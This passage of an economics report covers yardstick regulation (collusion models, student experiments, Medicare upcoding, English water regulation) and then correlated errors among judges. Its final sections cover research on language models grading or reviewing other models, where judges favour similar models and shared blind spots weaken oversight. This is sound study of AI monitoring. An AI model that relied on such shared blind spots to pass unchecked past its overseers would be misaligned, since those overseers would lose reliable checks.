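| | Neighbour stays at 20 | Neighbour goes to 12 |
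|---|---|---|
| Company stays at 20 | 0 | −32 |
| Company goes to 12 | +32 | 0 |

Two idle companies earn exactly what two efficient ones earn. Profit alone therefore gives them no reason to agree to be idle, but managers may have one if cutting costs is unpleasant work. Suppose avoiding it is worth 5 a year to each company's managers. An agreement to stay at 20 gives them 5 every year. A company that breaks it gets 32 in the first year, after which the neighbour cuts its costs too and both get nothing. If δ is what a payment due next year is worth today, as a share of its face value, the agreement holds when

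5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5 / (1 − δ) ≥ 32

or when δ is at least about 0.84. Managers who value next year's money at 90% of today's will stick to the agreement, and managers who value it at 70% will break it. The companies need not meet or sign anything, and the regulator sees two sets of accounts that confirm each other.

The same calculation appears in Chong and Huet (2006), *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*. In their model, two identical companies report whether conditions are good or bad, and they can save effort by reporting good conditions as bad. If the reports differ, the regulator knows that the company reporting bad conditions is lying, because a company in bad conditions has no reason to claim good ones. But if the regulator only fines the liar, collusion always holds, however impatient the companies are, because a company that tells the truth gets no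 reward and has to make the effort it could have avoided.

To break the agreement, the regulator has to reward the company that tells the truth. When the reward is A and the easy life is worth r, collusion holds only if δ is at least 1 − r/A. In the water example, the reward of 32 arises automatically because the company that moves to 12 still receives its neighbour's price of 20. In Chong and Huet's model, the regulator cannot raise the reward without limit, because a large enough reward would lead a company in bad conditions to claim good ones.

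Chong and Huet also consider auctioning both districts from time to time. A company that breaks an agreement to share the districts can win both and earn the extra profits of a monopoly that the regulator cannot compare with anything. The prospect of these profits can break the agreement, so the remedy depends on the possibility that the regulator will lose its yardstick. By their formula, if ten years of regulation follow each auction, the agreement fails for companies with a δ between about 0.50 and 0.92. More patient and less patient companies can still share the districts, and all companies can if only two or three years follow each auction.

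### Students as monopolists

Theory allows both collusion and competition in repeated games like these, so Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues tested the scheme on 58 students at Tilburg University (*Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, 2004). Each student ran a local monopoly and was paired with the same partner for 50 rounds. Students earned money from their monopoly's profit and from a bonus for slack, which was highest at a unit cost of 20, while the most efficient cost was 4. The game had no step for partners to exchange messages.

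For 16 pairs, each company's maximum price was its partner's cost, as Shleifer proposed. For the other 13, it was the average of both companies' costs, so a company that cut its cost by 1 also lowered its own maximum price by 0.5. Total surplus, in the last two rows, is the combined benefit to customers and companies as a share of the highest possible.

| | Limit is the partner's cost | Limit is the average of both |
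|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost if each acts alone | 4 | 13.1 |
| Predicted payoff if each acts alone | 144 | 353 |
| Payoff if both choose 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Payoff from breaking that agreement for a round | 544 | 441 |
| Average rounds, out of 50, with both at 20 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Predicted surplus if each acts alone | 100% | 91% |
| Surplus achieved | 76% | 88% |

Shleifer's rule should have produced the better result but produced the worse one. Its surplus of 76% was barely above the 73% that perfect collusion would give. Companies earn so little when they compete under Shleifer's rule that they gain 256 a round by colluding, against 47 under the average rule. Breaking the agreement is also more tempting under Shleifer's rule, but not by enough to offset this.

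The students coordinated through their choices. Those who had the lower cost in one round raised it in the next by an average of 2.7 under Shleifer's rule and 1.3 under the average-cost rule. Potters and colleagues suggest that raising one's cost was a clearer signal under Shleifer's rule, where it raises only the partner's price and so looks like an offer to cooperate. Under the average-cost rule, it also raises one's own price. Collusion weakened in the last few rounds, when there was little future profit left to protect.

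A later experiment at the University of Groningen gave a different ranking. Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, let the players chat before every round and varied the number and size of the companies. Under Shleifer's rule, the price should have fallen to 1 if the companies acted independently and stayed at 12 if they colluded perfectly. Over five industry structures, the average price was 9.71 under Shleifer's rule and 10.32 when the price was the size-weighted average of all the companies' costs, a difference that is only weakly significant. With two equal companies, the case Potters and colleagues studied, Shleifer's rule again gave the higher price, but the difference was not significant.

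Both rules did badly, which matters more than how they ranked. Groups colluded perfectly in 52.8% of rounds under each rule. Even in the other rounds, the price under Shleifer's rule averaged 7.29. The players could talk freely and faced no cartel law, so real companies may do better for their customers. But real companies also deal with one another for much longer than the players did, which could help them collude.

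Dijkstra and colleagues also tested a "best-practice" yardstick, under which every company is paid a price equal to the lowest cost in the group. Although it sounds the toughest, it led to the highest price, 11.65 in an industry of two unequal companies, with perfect collusion in 92% of rounds. A company that undercuts the rest lowers its own price along with theirs, so it gains nothing.

### Good results and tougher targets

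A company that cuts its costs shows the regulator what it can do. If the company expects the regulator to respond with a stricter target next time, it hides its ability. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It is also a commitment problem, because the company would reveal more if the regulator could promise not to use what it learned.

Shleifer's rule weakens the link by keeping a company's own results out of its price. In *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003) show that even a regulator who cannot make promises beyond the current year can get companies to reveal their true costs immediately, provided those costs are correlated, meaning they tend to be high or low together.

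Suppose that a company's cost per unit is either 9 or 12 and stays the same for five years. A company with a cost of 9 that claims 12 gains 3 on each of the 8 units it sells a year, which is 24 a year and 120 in all, ignoring interest. There is an 80% chance that its neighbour has the same cost. In the first year, the regulator offers any company that claims 12 a bet on its neighbour's report. The company receives a bonus of 40 if the neighbour also claims 12, and pays a penalty of 160 if the neighbour claims 9.

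- A company whose cost really is 12 expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 160 = 0.
- A company whose cost is 9 expects 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 160 = −120, which cancels everything it could gain by lying.

A slightly larger bet makes lying unprofitable. The regulator then knows both companies' costs and pays them, so the companies have nothing to lose from a later tightening. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche prove that this works over any number of years and with any degree of correlation.

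When costs are only weakly correlated, yardstick competition works only if the bonuses and penalties can be very large. If the neighbour's cost is the same 55% of the time instead of 80%, the bonus has to be 540 and the penalty 660, on sales worth less than 100 a year. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche acknowledge that if there is a limit on what a company can be made to pay, a series of one-year contracts no longer works, though a long contract can, because it spreads the payments over the years. They play down the limit because regulated firms are large and their shareholders hold many other investments. Their example of a large penalty is California's attempt to have electricity companies charged $9 billion. One of those companies was Enron, which was already bankrupt, so the example also shows why a regulator might never collect.

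The regulator needs to know more here than in Shleifer's scheme, because it must know how often the two costs agree to set the bet. It also has to rely on the neighbour's honesty. If two companies with costs of 9 both claim 12, each collects the bonus of 40 on top of the 24 a year, and neither gains by confessing while the other lies. Armstrong and Sappington warn that yardsticks based on reports can have such false outcomes as well as the truthful one. They cite Tangerås, who found that when companies can explicitly coordinate their reports, the value of yardstick competition becomes negligible as their private information about costs becomes perfectly correlated. Without collusion, correlation lets the regulator use one company to check the other, and more of it makes the check cheaper.

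## Yardstick regulation of hospitals, water companies and railways

In 1983, two years before Shleifer published his theory, the United States government began to pay hospitals in much the way he recommended. Medicare, its health insurance for older people, had been reimbursing hospitals after treatment for whatever charges it considered reasonable, and its spending was growing about six times as fast as consumer prices. It switched to a flat rate for each admission, which depends on the diagnostic group to which the hospital assigns the patient. Medicare calculates the rate from the average cost of treating that group across the country, then adjusts it for local wages and for whether the hospital is urban or rural.

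*Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås 2002) describes paying hospitals rates based on their average costs as yardstick competition. A hospital that treats a patient for less than the rate keeps the difference. When hospitals in general cut their costs, the average falls and the rates fall with it, so taxpayers get the savings.

### Shorter stays

Suppose Medicare pays a flat $5,000 for a certain kind of heart failure, and each day on the ward costs the hospital $400. Under the old system, Medicare paid roughly what a tenth day cost. Under the flat rate, the tenth day costs the hospital $400 and brings in nothing, so the hospital has a reason to send the patient home after nine.

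Between 1980 and 1985 the average hospital stay of Medicare patients fell by a quarter. Three of those years came before the reform, so the figure does not isolate the reform's effect. Shorter stays may also save less than they seem to, because the last days in hospital are usually the cheapest and the hospital's accounts leave out care that a nursing home or a relative provides afterwards.

The hospital saves the same 400 whether or not the patient was ready to leave, and critics soon worried that doctors would discharge people too early. Tangerås cites a 1987 study by Carroll and Erwin that found no sign that patients were leaving hospital sicker than before. He also quotes a 1991 survey by Feinglass and Holloway, which found "little direct, generalizable evidence" that the reform had reduced the quality of care. These findings are weak reassurance, because a patient who gets worse at home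 three weeks later is easy to miss in hospital records, and a national average can hide harm to a small group.

Tangerås points out that a flat rate also gives hospitals a reason to provide good care, because they earn more by attracting more patients. Suppose a hospital spends 4,000 on each patient and receives 5,000, so 1,000 patients bring in a profit of 1 million. Spending another 200 per patient on better nursing would cut the profit on each one to 800. The nursing pays for itself only if it attracts at least 250 more patients, which depends on whether patients and their doctors notice the improvement.

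Quality may therefore go up or down, and Tangerås argues that it would reach the right level only by coincidence. He concludes that a regulator should deal with cost and quality together. The regulator could build an indicator of quality from patients' assessments, records of injuries caused by treatment, and outside reviews of doctors. In his model, yardstick competition lets the regulator pay hospitals less for what they know about their own costs, and the regulator does best to spend the savings on both more efficient production and better quality.

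### Patients in better-paid categories

Medicare's diagnostic groups adjust for differences in patients, much as the allowance for rocky ground adjusted for differences in terrain among water companies. Without them, a hospital with very sick patients would look wasteful. But unlike a water company, which can't change its terrain, a hospital can influence the adjustment because it decides how to record its patients.

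*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny 2005) studies a 1988 reform that caused large price changes for 43% of Medicare admissions. Hospitals responded mainly by "upcoding", recording patients under the diagnosis codes whose prices had risen most. For-profit hospitals did this more than others. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses, or gave them more intensive or better care. This weakens the hope that hospitals will improve their care to compete for profitable patients, at least for particular diagnoses.

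In an invented example of how upcoding affects a yardstick, each hospital has 60 simple cases that cost 4 each and 40 complicated cases that cost 8 each, for a total of 560. Some hospitals record 20 of their simple cases as complicated.

| | Price of a simple case | Price of a complicated case | Income of an honest hospital | Income of a hospital that upcodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Medicare recalculates its prices | 4 | 8 | 560 | 640 |
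| After it recalculates, when nearly all hospitals upcode | 4 | 6.67 | 507 | 560 |

Hospitals that upcode at first gain 80 without treating anyone differently. The mild cases they label "complicated" then lower the average cost of that category, and with it the price Medicare pays. Medicare recovers its money, but the honest hospital now loses 53 a year and will go bankrupt unless it also upcodes. Yardstick regulation can therefore spread a bad practice through an industry without collusion.

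Hospitals can't recode a patient's age, but they have some discretion over whether to classify a case as simple or complicated, so Medicare has to audit their records. Electricity distributors can also raise their profits under benchmarking without becoming more efficient, as Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt describe in work included in the Regulation Body of Knowledge's reading list for regulators, *Principles of Using Efficiency Measures for Yardstick Regulation*.

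### Japanese railways and a company's own cost

Japan uses yardsticks to cap the prices of regional transport monopolies, including railways. The regulator takes the average operating cost of all the companies as the standard, and there are no bonuses or fines (Harada and Yamauchi, 2014, *Yardstick Competition and Franchise Bidding*). The average that limits each company's price includes its own cost, as in one of the two rules in the Tilburg experiment.

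A company whose own cost is included in an average of n companies keeps a share of 1 − 1/n of what it saves. Suppose a railway can cut its costs by 10, and its managers would regard the effort as a burden worth 7. With only one other railway in the average, it keeps 5, so the managers don't bother. With four railways in the average, it would keep 7.5, which is enough. Harada and Yamauchi prove that with two companies the saving has to be at least twice the burden, whereas under Shleifer's rule the saving only has to match the burden. The United States has thousands of hospitals, so a single hospital's cost hardly affects its own rate.

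Including a company's own figures does more damage if the regulator relies on what companies tell it about their circumstances. Harada and Yamauchi show that each company then does best to claim bad conditions, whatever the others claim. Under Shleifer's rule a company gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth, so Harada and Yamauchi's conclusion that companies will always be honest is stronger than their model supports.

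Despite these weaknesses, the field evidence is favourable. Harada and Yamauchi cite three studies of Japanese railways, published in 1997, 2009 and 2012, which found that yardstick competition led companies to cut their costs. The studies estimated cost functions, equations that predict a railway's costs from its output and other circumstances. If something else that affects costs changed at the same time and is missing from the equation, its effect can be mistaken for that of yardstick competition. Harada and Yamauchi don't report how large the savings were, so the studies are better evidence that the scheme works than of how well it works.

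Harada and Yamauchi would rather auction the right to run each service. The regulator can then raise the subsidy until effort is worthwhile for the winner, whereas under an average-cost rule it can't change the strength of the incentive. But in their auction the cheaper of two bidders wins both regions, and the regulator then has no other operator to compare it with, as Chong and Huet's model showed.

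### How Ofwat compares water companies

The water companies of England and Wales, privatized in 1989, are the best-known example of yardstick regulation. Every five years their economic regulator, Ofwat, decides how much each may spend and charge. Its 2024 review covered a £104 billion programme. According to the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), these reviews rely mainly on statistical comparison across the whole industry.

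Such comparisons start from the companies' accounts. In a simple version, the regulator might find that costs across the industry are close to £60 per household plus £4,000 per kilometre of pipe. It can then compare each company's spending with the equation's prediction. The figures for these three companies are invented.

| Company | Households | Pipe (km) | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Actual cost per household | Difference from prediction |
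|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | £120m | £138m | £138 | +15% |
| B | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | £80m | £84m | £84 | +5% |
| C | 500,000 | 10,000 | £70m | £63m | £126 | −10% |

By cost per household, C looks much worse than B. Allowing for its long pipes, it is the most efficient of the three.

Each company will want the regulator's cost equation to include whatever makes its own job harder, such as hills, old towns or hard water. Many of these requests are reasonable, but together they can ruin the comparison. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so with two companies and one circumstance to allow for, the equation attributes the whole difference in their costs to that circumstance and none of it to waste. The same happens with ten companies and nine circumstances. More adjustments make the comparison fairer but require more companies. Using several years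 of figures helps less than it seems to, because a company that was wasteful last year is usually wasteful this year too.

### Mergers and the number of companies

A household in Kent can't buy its water from a company in Yorkshire, so a merger between the two areas' water companies would not reduce the household's choice and would raise few objections in an ordinary competition inquiry. But it would leave Ofwat with one fewer company to compare. The Water Industry Act 1991 therefore provides a special test for mergers between water companies, based on whether the merger would prejudice Ofwat's ability to make comparisons.

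Nine companies in England provide both water and sewerage, and Welsh Water does so in Wales. Others, such as South East Water, supply only water. Thirteen companies asked the regulator, Ofwat, for extra funding in 2026, so Ofwat has at least that many to compare.

The effect of a merger depends on how many companies are left and how the regulator compares them. Suppose the regulator subtracts the average of the other companies' results from each company's own, and each company's luck is independent with a variance of 1. Going from ten other companies to nine then raises the variance of the noise only from 1.10 to 1.11, while going from two to one raises it from 1.5 to 2.

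A merger can do more harm when the regulator sets its target by the best company. If costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, the cheapest of ten companies will on average be about 15% below the mean, the cheapest of five about 12%, and the cheaper of two about 6%. Mergers that reduced ten companies to five would thus raise the cost target by nearly 4% of the mean, even if no company became less efficient. Some of the best company's lead is luck, though, so a regulator that sets the same target for every company requires the others to match that luck as well as the best company's effort.

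The effect of a merger also depends on which company disappears. The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, rates each of the nine English companies from one to four stars every year. For 2025 Severn Trent got four stars and no other company got more than two. If Severn Trent merged with a one-star company and the two reported a single result, regulators could lose their only current proof that four stars are possible.

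A regulator with too few domestic companies to compare can use foreign ones. A study listed by the Regulation Body of Knowledge found no significant difference in efficiency between electricity generators on small islands and those elsewhere, and suggested using the latter as comparators. However, the further away a regulator looks, the more differences it has to allow for.

### When every company does badly

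The nine English companies earned 25 stars between them for 2023 and 19 for 2024, according to *Water and sewerage companies in England* (2025). For 2025 they earned 16 out of a possible 36, the lowest total since the ratings began in 2011. Southern, South West, Thames and Yorkshire got one star each. Anglian, Northumbrian, United Utilities and Wessex got two, a rating the agency describes as requiring improvement.

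The average environmental rating of England's water companies fell from 2.8 stars to 1.8 in two years. A company with two stars at the start and end would have gone from below average to above average without improving. Cook reports in *England's water companies post worst environmental score on record* that tougher criteria explain part of the drop, so the companies' performance may have declined less than the ratings suggest. But a scheme that paid companies by their position relative to the average would have rewarded the two-star companies for 2025.

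The problem extended beyond a few companies. The Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance* counted 2,991 pollution incidents across England and Wales in 2025, 84 of them serious. MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee complained that the industry had failed for many years to reduce wastewater pollution while complying with the regulations.

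Cost comparison can even penalize a company that behaves better than the rest. Suppose that keeping sewers sound costs 10 a household each year, and every company spends 7. An equation based on their accounts treats 7 as the normal cost. If one company then spends the full 10, it looks inefficient, and its owners have to pay the other 3. It is not clear how much of the industry's trouble arose this way, but Frontier Economics' *Insights from the Cunliffe review* notes that the commission chaired by Sir Jon Cunliffe found Ofwat's oversight of the industry's infrastructure and finances inadequate. The commission proposed new mechanisms to ensure that companies have enough money for maintenance.

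Efficiency comparisons can also miss debt. Two companies with the same pipes, staff and running costs look equally efficient, even if one has borrowed twice as much. City AM's *Ofwat to be scrapped in sweeping water reforms* reported that Thames Water, the largest company, owed more than £16 billion in 2025. By December 2026 the opposition Liberal Democrats put the figure at £20 billion and said that more than a quarter of customers' bills went on servicing it. Ranking the companies by debt would have picked out Thames, but if all had borrowed too much, the average would have made heavy borrowing look normal.

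Some results have been much better. Drinking water met the required standards in 99.97% of tests, and companies have cut sewer flooding of homes and businesses by 43% in recent years. Part of the difference may be that the Drinking Water Inspectorate judges tap water against fixed limits, so a company can't pass merely because other companies are failing. Bad tap water and sewer flooding also harm a company's own customers, who complain, while sewage in a river mostly harms people and wildlife downstream.

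### Replacing Ofwat

The commission wanted Ofwat's statistical comparisons of companies to continue, informed by the findings of supervisors who would get to know each company. It also recommended a single regulator in England to combine Ofwat, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the water work of the Environment Agency and Natural England, which would put costs and pollution under one body.

The government announced in July 2025 that it would abolish Ofwat, and accepted many of the commission's other proposals in a white paper in January 2026. In September it said the planned Water Bill would remove the limits, all below 3%, on the government's shareholdings in the big English companies. If the state then bought several of them, the companies being compared would share an owner as well as a regulator.

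In late November the Cabinet Office's *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities* said the bill would come in 2027. As of early December 2026, the government had not published it, and Ofwat was still operating. Ofwat had just provisionally approved another £3.4 billion of spending, and the next price review is due in 2029.

The government has tied one penalty to a fixed standard. LBC's *People are sick of excuses* reported that rules introduced in 2025 automatically bar the bosses of the four one-star companies from bonuses. The ban would have covered all nine companies if each had received one star.

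Supervisors can find problems that comparison misses, but they have to work closely with the companies they judge. In *Reforming the water sector*, published in November 2026, the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee gave the new regulator only tentative support, partly because it feared regulatory capture. This happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The committee asked for audits by the environment department, independent analysis from regional water authorities, and strict rules on recruitment.

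## Why comparison needs independent comparators

The average star rating of England's water companies fell from 2.8 to 1.8, partly because the criteria became tougher and probably also because performance got worse. A regulator who scored each company against the average would have removed both effects, because this method cancels out whatever the companies have in common. That is fair for shared circumstances, such as stricter marking or a wet year, but it also hides shared failings.

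We cannot tell from the figures alone which of the two histories has happened. In the first pair of water companies, one reports a cost of 12 per unit and its neighbour 9, and either history would produce those costs.

| | Hard ground | One bad contractor |
|---|---|---|
| What a well-run company would spend | 9 | 6 |
| Waste that both companies share | 0 | 3 |
| Further waste at the first company | 3 | 3 |
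| First company's cost | 12 | 12 |
| Second company's cost | 9 | 9 |

The difference is 3 in both columns. In the right-hand column, the customers of both companies pay for pipes that the same contractor laid badly, yet the second company looks efficient.

The rule for weighting a rival's sales has the same weakness. The more closely two salespeople's results move together, the more weight it gives the rival's result, on the assumption that a slump or boom is affecting both. If their results move together because one trainer taught both the same bad sales pitch, the rule also cancels the effect of the pitch.

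To find a failing that organizations share, an overseer must compare them with something that does not have it. This can be a fixed standard, such as the legal limit for lead in drinking water, or a comparator with a different history. For example, an overseer could find the cost of the work rules at Minnesota's eight iron mines by comparing them with Brazilian mines that lacked those rules, but not by comparing them with one another.

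### How many judges there really are

Likeness also limits what an overseer gains by asking several judges. Suppose a buyer asks n surveyors to value a house and averages their answers. Each surveyor's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

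With m independent surveyors it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as good as the n judges the buyer actually has:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one household.

| Correlation between judges' errors | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | Limit as judges are added |
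|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula assumes that all the judges are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the overseer gives their answers equal weight. It also covers only the scatter in their errors. If every surveyor values houses 5% too high, the correlation does not reflect this bias, and averaging does not remove it.

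The last row of the table uses a figure measured in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro tested three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had since been resolved. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier work found among human forecasters, and concludes that the three companies' models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

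That conclusion is too strong, because much of the correlation comes from the questions. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If two forecasters toss separate coins to decide whether to say 25% or 75%, on questions where yes and no are equally common, their errors still have a correlation of 0.8, because both forecasts are measured against the same outcome. The same effect would raise the correlation between human forecasters if they answered the same questions, so the comparison with 0.1 to 0.3 is not like for like.

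All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their mean squared errors were also about twice that of the combined forecast of humans on Metaculus, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the models' errors. These were older models, and forecasts from current ones may be more or less correlated.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers have studied the same problem since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority result becomes the output. The method works well if teams that do not talk to each other make different mistakes.

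Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), this happened 1,255 times.

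In a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog, Knight and Leveson reject, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that program versions fail independently, but only for "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". When supporters of multiversion programming attacked the paper, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only this aspect of the method. Three programs with some shared faults may still be better than one.

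Programmers who never meet can fail together because some cases are hard for everybody. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older model of this effect to a builder who makes mistakes and a checker who looks for them:

share of cases in which a mistake gets through = builder's average error rate × checker's average miss rate + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the checker misses errors most often in the cases where the builder makes them most often. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and the builder errs in 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones.

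| Checker | Misses in easy cases | Misses in hard cases | Average miss rate | Mistakes that get through, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25 |
| Finds the same cases hard as the builder | 5% | 45% | 25% | 41 |
| Strong where the builder is weak | 45% | 5% | 25% | 9 |

All three checkers would get the same score on a general test. The last one does better than an independent checker would. Earlier theorists of software reliability showed that teams forced to use different methods can in principle achieve this.

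Ghanem argues that language models weaken a common safeguard, the standard that whoever independently checks software must be technically, managerially and financially separate from its developer. Two companies can meet this standard and still license the same model, or use different models trained on the same public code. Ghanem therefore treats independence as something an overseer has to measure for each pair of companies.

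### The interceptor program again

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, 27 made no mistakes in a million cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 shared failures, compared with about 3 expected.

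Most of the shared failures came from one geometry problem. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle will contain them if they form a long, thin triangle. Agents from different companies, writing in different languages, made this mistake.

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible trio of programs and let each trio vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they present as strong evidence for the method. But much of that drop came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for 218 of the 387. Its two partners nearly always outvoted it. Voting did much less about the shared mistake, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs make. The worst trio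 failed 419 times, as did the trios at the 95th and 99th percentiles.

A larger test gave a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. Programs that passed three basic tests also passed all the others 88% of the time. A vote among three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote among five to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, but only 27% and 24% when all the voters came from the same model. Telling a model to be unconventional made little difference. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones.

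Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. Part of this may result from their score, which is the number of standard deviations by which two programs' shared failures exceed chance. On ten tests, two programs that fail exactly the same ones score 3. If one program fails a single test and the other fails five including that one, they score only 1, although the first program's only failure is shared. Pairs of unequal quality therefore tend to look more independent than they are.

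### The same wrong answer

Researchers can compare many more models with multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score, and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
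| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and on HuggingFace so did models with the same underlying architecture. Accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. Different company names don't reliably indicate different models. Google's text-unicorn and a model sold by Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

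Comparing models' agreement with a random baseline exaggerates how alike they are, because people who write exams try to make some wrong answers tempting. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and models that get it wrong pick the tempting one 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. When two models that choose independently are both wrong, they will agree 54% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random. An error in the answer key has a similar effect.

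Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for how tempting each wrong answer was. For each pair among 38 models, including versions as recent as GPT-5.6, they estimated this from the answers of the other 36. The two models in a pair still agreed more than expected. Tieman and Markou then examined whether an overseer could predict from other evidence which pairs would fail together.

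Tieman and Markou had every model answer 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much more a program could compress two models' answers together than separately. Answers that share patterns compress better together because describing one helps to describe the other. They then removed the part of the effect that comes from using the same characters equally often. Models that differed more on this measure tended to fail together less on ten unrelated tests. The rank correlation was −0.22 after allowing for the models' ability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten tests, but clearly different from zero on only four.

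Excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models to 0.086 for the most different pairs, where 0 is chance. An overseer can roughly halve the problem by choosing very different models instead of very similar ones, but cannot remove it. Checking whether two models' answers had similar meanings did not help predict shared failures.

Shared errors can also make exit less useful. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Not all of these applicants were misjudged, since good judges would also agree about weak applicants. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way gains little by trying another firm.

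### Models as judges of other models

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' work, because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that would answer a question wrongly marks the right answer as wrong.

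Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this favouritism more carefully. They first needed a measure of likeness that two models would not score highly on just by being accurate. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options will agree 65% of the time by chance, 64% by both being right and 1.3% by choosing the same wrong answer. Their measure is

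likeness = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 80% of the questions, their likeness is 0.42. Likeness is 0 for models that agree as often as chance predicts and 1 for models that always agree. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so it also counts partial agreement.

Nine language models marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right 71% of the time and those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Judges still tended to give better marks to models more similar to themselves after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35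 to 0.65 depending on the judge. An overseer therefore cannot avoid this bias just by preventing models from marking their own answers.

Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, the models that people most need help checking will also be the hardest to check with other models.

Using a different model still seems to help in some tasks. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by it and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But two reviews by the best outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model may just have been a better reviewer. The evidence is also weak because Song threw out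 one run whose records might not have been genuine model output, and could not verify the original model's other records.

A fact-checking study was less encouraging. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), some models proposed quotations for or against a claim and another model audited the quotations. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the verdicts more accurate, or make their errors more independent of the errors a single model made on the same claims. Neither did using a larger auditor.

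Feng, Wang and colleagues make the best case for variety in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026). They collected 61 small models that academic researchers had trained for different purposes, and combined up to 32 of them in 14 ways. The best combinations beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by an average of 17%, although that model is more than twice as large as all 32 put together. They also solved over 15% of the problems that every member had failed alone.

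The three most successful methods trained the members further, so variety alone did not achieve this. An overseer also needs a different measure. A pool of specialists gets more answers right if some member knows what the others do not, even if they all share a few blind spots. An overseer who relies on one model to expose another is most concerned with those shared blind spots.

### Copies in a tournament

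Similarity between contestants can also change how hard they try. This argument is the report's own. The calculation that a prize gap of 3.5 makes effort worthwhile in the sales contest held the rival's effort fixed.

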